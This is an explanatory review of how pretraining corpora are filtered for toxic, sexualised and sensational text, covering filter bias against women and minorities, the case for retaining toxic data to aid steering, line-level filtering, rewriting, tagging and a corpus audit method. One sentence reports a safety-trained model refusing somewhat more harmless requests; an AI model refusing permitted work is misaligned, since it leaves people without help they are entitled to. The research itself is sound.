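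Longpre and colleagues caution that the models may have done worse partly because they had less data. That is possible, but their quality filter cut C4 to 73% of its original size and raised the average by 1.2%, so losing a quarter of the data doesn't always hurt. A model trained on a random 76% of C4 would be a better comparison.

Models trained on the most heavily filtered data were also the worst at identifying toxic text, even after extra training on labelled examples. On every test set, the best model was trained on data from which the *least* toxic pages had been removed. Developers use language models to label web pages for filtering, so a model that has seen very little fetishising language may label the next corpus poorly.

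Dropping whole sources has a similar cost. Removing books from the Pile, which reduced toxic generation the most, also lowered question answering by 2.7%.

### Who disappears from the data

Stranisci and Hardmeier counted how many mentions of named people each filter would remove from their web samples. They sorted the people by gender and by Western or post-colonial origin. The post-colonial group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

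| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Likeness to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

C4's word list removes mentions of Western women nearly twice as often as mentions of Western men. But because it removes few mentions overall, women's share of all mentions falls only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The OpenWebText filter instead raises women's share to 24.7%.

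The word-list figures probably understate how much C4's filter removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only mentions in the flagged sentences, but the filter dropped the whole page, including everyone else named on it.

Developers would want some of this text removed. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic performer, which was not among the five most common occupations before filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier accept that this isn't necessarily bad. But any of these filters that uses a word list would also remove a news report about a performer suing a studio if the report contained a listed word.

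The study covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it can't show how filtering affects a page of advice for gay teenagers. The usual reference for that is a 2021 audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues. Arnett and colleagues cite it, along with another study, as evidence that blocking pornography also reduces the amount of LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English.

### The case for keeping some of it

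Some researchers think developers should keep toxic text on purpose. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model has to learn what toxicity is before anyone can reliably suppress it.

Their argument starts from how models store concepts. A model represents many more concepts than its internal lists of numbers have dimensions, so the concepts have to overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction that represents concept *i*, scaled to length 1, then its overlap with other concepts is

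*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*.

If a concept's overlap with other concepts is 0, a developer can turn it down without affecting any of them. An overlap of 1 means that it shares its direction with another concept, so turning one down changes both. In a toy model with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, a rare concept's overlap fell as the researchers added more examples of it. A language model trained on hardly any toxic text might therefore represent toxicity in a direction that overlaps with that of something harmless.

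To test this on real text, the team trained models with about a billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps of 5% up to 25%, and trained each version twice. They then tried to make the models less toxic. One method, steering, finds the internal directions that separate toxic from harmless text and pushes the model away from toxicity as it writes.

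The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. Lower is better in every column, including the last, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| C4 only | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
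| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan posts made the model considerably more toxic. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4 model with the same steering, and it predicted text almost as well. Strong steering made its predictions much worse, raising perplexity from 14 without steering to about 25 (a loss of 3.23).

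The benefit also appeared with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. After it, the model trained with 4chan posts scored 13.0 on RealToxicityPrompts and the C4 model scored 29.7. The gap was much smaller after ordinary training on good answers (25.8 against 28.0). In the steering tests, the benefit shrank once 4chan posts made up more than 10% of the data.

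The 4chan experiment is decent evidence that removing every toxic page can backfire, but the result doesn't transfer easily to sexualised web pages. 4chan posts come from one site and have a distinctive style, which may have made them easy for the model to separate from everything else. A leering sentence in a sports profile has no such style. The experiment also used a large amount of 4chan text, whereas only 0.9% of FineWeb pages contain toxic sexual material. C4 contains some too, so we can infer little from the experiment about removing the last per cent.

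Maini and colleagues and Li and colleagues both think that training a model to behave well doesn't erase what it learned in pretraining, but they draw opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues want the model to learn toxicity clearly so that developers can suppress it, while Maini and colleagues want to keep unsafe patterns from forming. Which approach is better may depend on who controls the finished model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep steering it, but anyone who downloads an open model can switch the steering off.

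### Scoring usefulness and harm separately

Developers could also give each page one score for usefulness and another for harm, and set a condition on each.

In *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) used a large model to rate 320,000 Hindi documents from 1 to 5 for educational value and, separately, for toxicity. They trained small classifiers on these ratings and ran them on 83.6 million documents. The 498,892 documents that scored 4 or 5 for toxicity went into a separate collection, which other researchers can use to study toxicity.

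Those documents are 0.6% of the total but contain 1.7% of the tokens, because they average about 3,100 tokens each, compared with about 1,100 for the others. Counting pages would therefore understate how much of this text a model is trained on.

The harm score can miss sexual content because the Hindi toxicity instructions describe insults, hate speech and threats but don't mention sexual content. The educational instructions do mention it and assign it the lowest score. An erotic story without insults, hate speech or threats could therefore score low on both scales and stay in the main collection. The team trained one model on that whole collection and the other only on Hindi documents with an educational score of at least 3, which should exclude the story.

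In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) kept all 116 million documents in their corpus and gave each one three scores: educational value, science and technology content, and toxicity. Whoever trains on the corpus can then choose the threshold. The toxicity classifier had an F1 of 0.78 against GPT-4o's ratings. The training experiments tested the effect of adding educational and scientific documents, but not of removing toxic ones.

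Almeida and colleagues found that FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which learned from English pages, had an F1 of 0.48 on Portuguese pages, compared with 0.77 for one trained on Portuguese. They also found in preliminary tests that language models rate broad properties such as "quality" inconsistently, so they asked about narrower ones. Narrower questions would probably also be better for measuring sensationalism, such as whether the headline describes a victim's body or clothes.

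The harm score should also separate toxic pages from topical ones. In FineWeb, topical sexual pages (1.4%) outnumber toxic ones (0.9%), so a filter that removed every page about sex would lose more sex education and similar material than pornography. A filter based on HarmFormer, which catches an estimated 77% of toxic sexual pages, would cut them from 0.9% to about 0.2% and keep most of the topical ones. It would remove a much smaller share of toxic violence, where HarmFormer's recall is far lower.

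### Deleting lines instead of pages

Line-level filtering is the obvious treatment for the crime story with sexual teasers underneath, because it can remove the teasers and keep the story.

*FinerWeb-10BT* used GPT-4o mini to label 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb pages. The model came up with its own labels for bad lines, which the paper then grouped into eight categories. About 86% of the lines were clean. Promotion and spam accounted for 2.23%, and offensive or inappropriate content for 0.74%, or 2,433 lines. Those 2,433 lines came from at most about 12% of the pages, and probably from far fewer, because bad lines tend to occur together.

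The team then trained a small classifier on these labels to filter a larger sample. Small models trained on the filtered text did better on a common-sense test and reached the same scores sooner, with up to 25% less data. These gains come from removing all eight kinds of bad line, most of which are material such as citations and leftover formatting.

The small classifier was worst at separating offensive lines from the rest, and its mistakes were mostly bad lines labelled as clean. This may be partly because it classified each line alone, while GPT-4o mini received up to 15 consecutive lines at once. For example, "See what she wore to the beach" looks harmless without the nine similar links around it.

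Deleting lines can also damage good pages. An article that quotes a racist speech to condemn it could lose the quotation but keep the condemnation. If the filter deletes a crime story's lurid headline, the model still trains on all the details the reporter chose for the same effect. In fetishising profiles, the problem is how much space the description gets, so it isn't clear which line the filter should delete.

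### Fitting the classifier to the corpus

Toxicity classifiers work badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, so Arnett and colleagues built one for their corpus of old books and newspapers. They had Llama 3.1 label two million passages and trained a small classifier, Celadon, on about 640,000 of them. Labelling 100,000 passages on one H100 chip took 205 minutes with Llama and 5 minutes with Celadon.

Celadon scores each passage from 0 to 3 on five kinds of harm: racial, gender-based, religious and disability-based discrimination, and violence. A neutral mention of violence or a stereotype gets 0. The violence category includes overly graphic descriptions, so it is one of the few definitions that come close to covering gory reporting. Celadon has no category for explicit sexual content.

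The pipeline treats a passage mainly according to the sum of its five scores. It leaves most passages with a total of 3 or less unchanged, adds a content warning to those with 4 to 6 (or a single score of 3), and has a language model rewrite those with 7 or more.

Under this rule, a passage with the highest score for both misogyny and violence totals only 6 and gets a warning, while one with milder scores in four or five categories can reach 7. Anyone who uses this method to filter lurid crime stories should set a limit for each category as well as for the total.

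The human check was also small, as the team chose Llama by comparing its labels with people's scores on 15 passages. Measured against Llama's labels, Celadon's accuracy was between 70% and 75%, weighted to keep the many harmless passages from dominating the result. Arnett and colleagues treat Celadon as a first pass and use a large model to recheck whatever it flags.

### Rewriting harmful pages

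Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful pages on a much larger scale. They scored pages from 0 to 5 for harm with two classifiers and used the higher score to catch as many harmful pages as possible. A Llama model then rewrote pages in formats such as podcasts and classroom lectures, adding context so that each sentence would be safe to read on its own. This produced over 100 billion tokens. They also turned pages with a score of 4 or 5, including sexual ones, into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

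A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with filtering, rewriting, refusals and tags produced harmful answers in 8.4% of attacks designed to elicit them, compared with 38.8% without these measures. Its scores on standard benchmarks didn't fall, but it refused somewhat more harmless requests. These results reflect the combined measures, not filtering alone. Because the attacks ask for harmful help, the results also don't show that the model sexualises people less.

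Rewriting can also change the facts. The lynching postcard page from FineWeb-Edu became a conversation between a parent and a child. The original gives the town, the state, the year and the number of victims in the picture. The printed opening of the new version omits all of these and adds that the people were hanging from trees. A rewritten murder report could go wrong in the same way, and an invented detail about a real victim might be worse than the lurid original.

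### Tagging and describing pages

An alternative that takes fewer resources is to keep the original text and mark it. Maini and colleagues insert a marker into harmful passages during pretraining, so that the model learns which kinds of text tend to follow it. When the model generates text, a search procedure steers it toward continuations that make the marker unlikely.

Li and colleagues tested two older versions of this idea for comparison. One labels each text as toxic or harmless in a sentence placed before it, and later prompts the model with the harmless label. It cut toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

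The main weakness of tags is that they depend on the classifier that assigns them. If the classifier misses a fetishising advertisement, the model trains on it as an example of acceptable text. The older method would even explicitly label the advertisement as acceptable.

*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes an image generator trained on about three billion pictures. Its developers removed duplicates and AI-generated images, but kept pictures with watermarks or blurry faces and mentioned these flaws in the captions.

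An early experiment compared an unfiltered version of one image source with a version that had passed extra filters for properties such as size, brightness and watermarks. The filters kept 43% of the images.

| Test (higher is better) | Without extra filters | With extra filters |
|---|---|---|
| DPG-Bench | 82.42 | 82.41 |
| GenEval | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| OneIG, overall | 0.436 | 0.348 |
| OneIG, text in images | 0.524 | 0.118 |

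The filtered model became much worse at putting readable text into pictures, probably because the filters removed many pictures that contained text. Such pictures could be filtered out because scanned pages are very bright and a watermark detector may flag any lettering.

The source's own check for sexual content had already been applied and stayed in place, so the experiment doesn't support keeping sexual pictures. It also compared filtering with no filtering, so it doesn't show how much the descriptions helped. For text, Idahl and colleagues' page labels could supply similar descriptions, although none of the labels covers sensationalism.

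### An audit that a corpus builder could run

A developer needs to know what is in the corpus before deciding how to treat it. A useful audit would take a few people several weeks and wouldn't require training any models.

The first step is to sample pages at random within bands of the quality score, for example below and above the cutoff. If *W* is a band's share of the corpus and *p* is the rate of sexualised pages in it, the overall rate is the sum of *W* × *p* over all bands. Suppose 92% of pages are below the cutoff and 8% are above it, and reviewers read 5,000 from each band. They find 60 sexualised pages in the lower band (1.2%) and 5 in the upper band (0.1%). The corpus-wide rate is 0.92 × 1.2% + 0.08 × 0.1% = 1.1%. Pooling the two samples would give 0.65%, which is far too low.

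The sample has to be large because the material is rare. In a random sample of *n* pages, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

At FineWeb's rate of 0.9%, a sample of 10,000 pages would contain about 90 cases. The margin of error would be roughly 0.2 percentage points, so the true rate would probably be between 0.7% and 1.1%. A sample of 1,000 pages would contain about nine cases, and its margin of 0.6 points would be too wide to distinguish FineWeb's rate from C4's 0.5%. If reviewers find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of pages reviewed, or 0.03% for 10,000 pages.

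Reviewers should label sexual, violent and sensational content separately, since one page can be all three, and note whether each page is toxic or topical. They should also record where the material appears, because a teaser below a story can be removed at the line level, while a profile with a leering tone throughout has to be dropped or rewritten. At a minute per page, 10,000 pages take one person about 167 hours. Several people should read at least part of the sample and publish how often they disagree, because the measured rate of sexualised content depends heavily on how many readers must object before a page is counted.

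Reviewers can then use the labels to measure how well a filter works, provided they also read pages it did not flag. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of a million pages, and a check of 500 flagged pages finds that 80% are harmful, which implies 8,000 harmful pages. Reviewers then read 5,000 of the other 990,000 pages and find 10 harmful ones, which implies another 1,980. Recall, the share of all harmful pages that the filter flags, is 8,000 / 9,980, or about 80%. Because this estimate relies on only ten missed pages, the true figure could be anywhere from about 69% to 89%. Reading more of the unflagged pages would narrow that range.

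The developer should report what remains after filtering. Maini and colleagues propose a "Data Safety Report Card" for every released dataset, listing its safety scores and how often each type of harmful text appears. For sexualised and sensational material, the card should give shares of tokens as well as pages, the rates above and below the quality cutoff, and the filter's recall. It should also give the share of pages about women, sexual minorities and ethnic groups that the filter removed, with a sample of those pages so that others can judge whether removing them was right.
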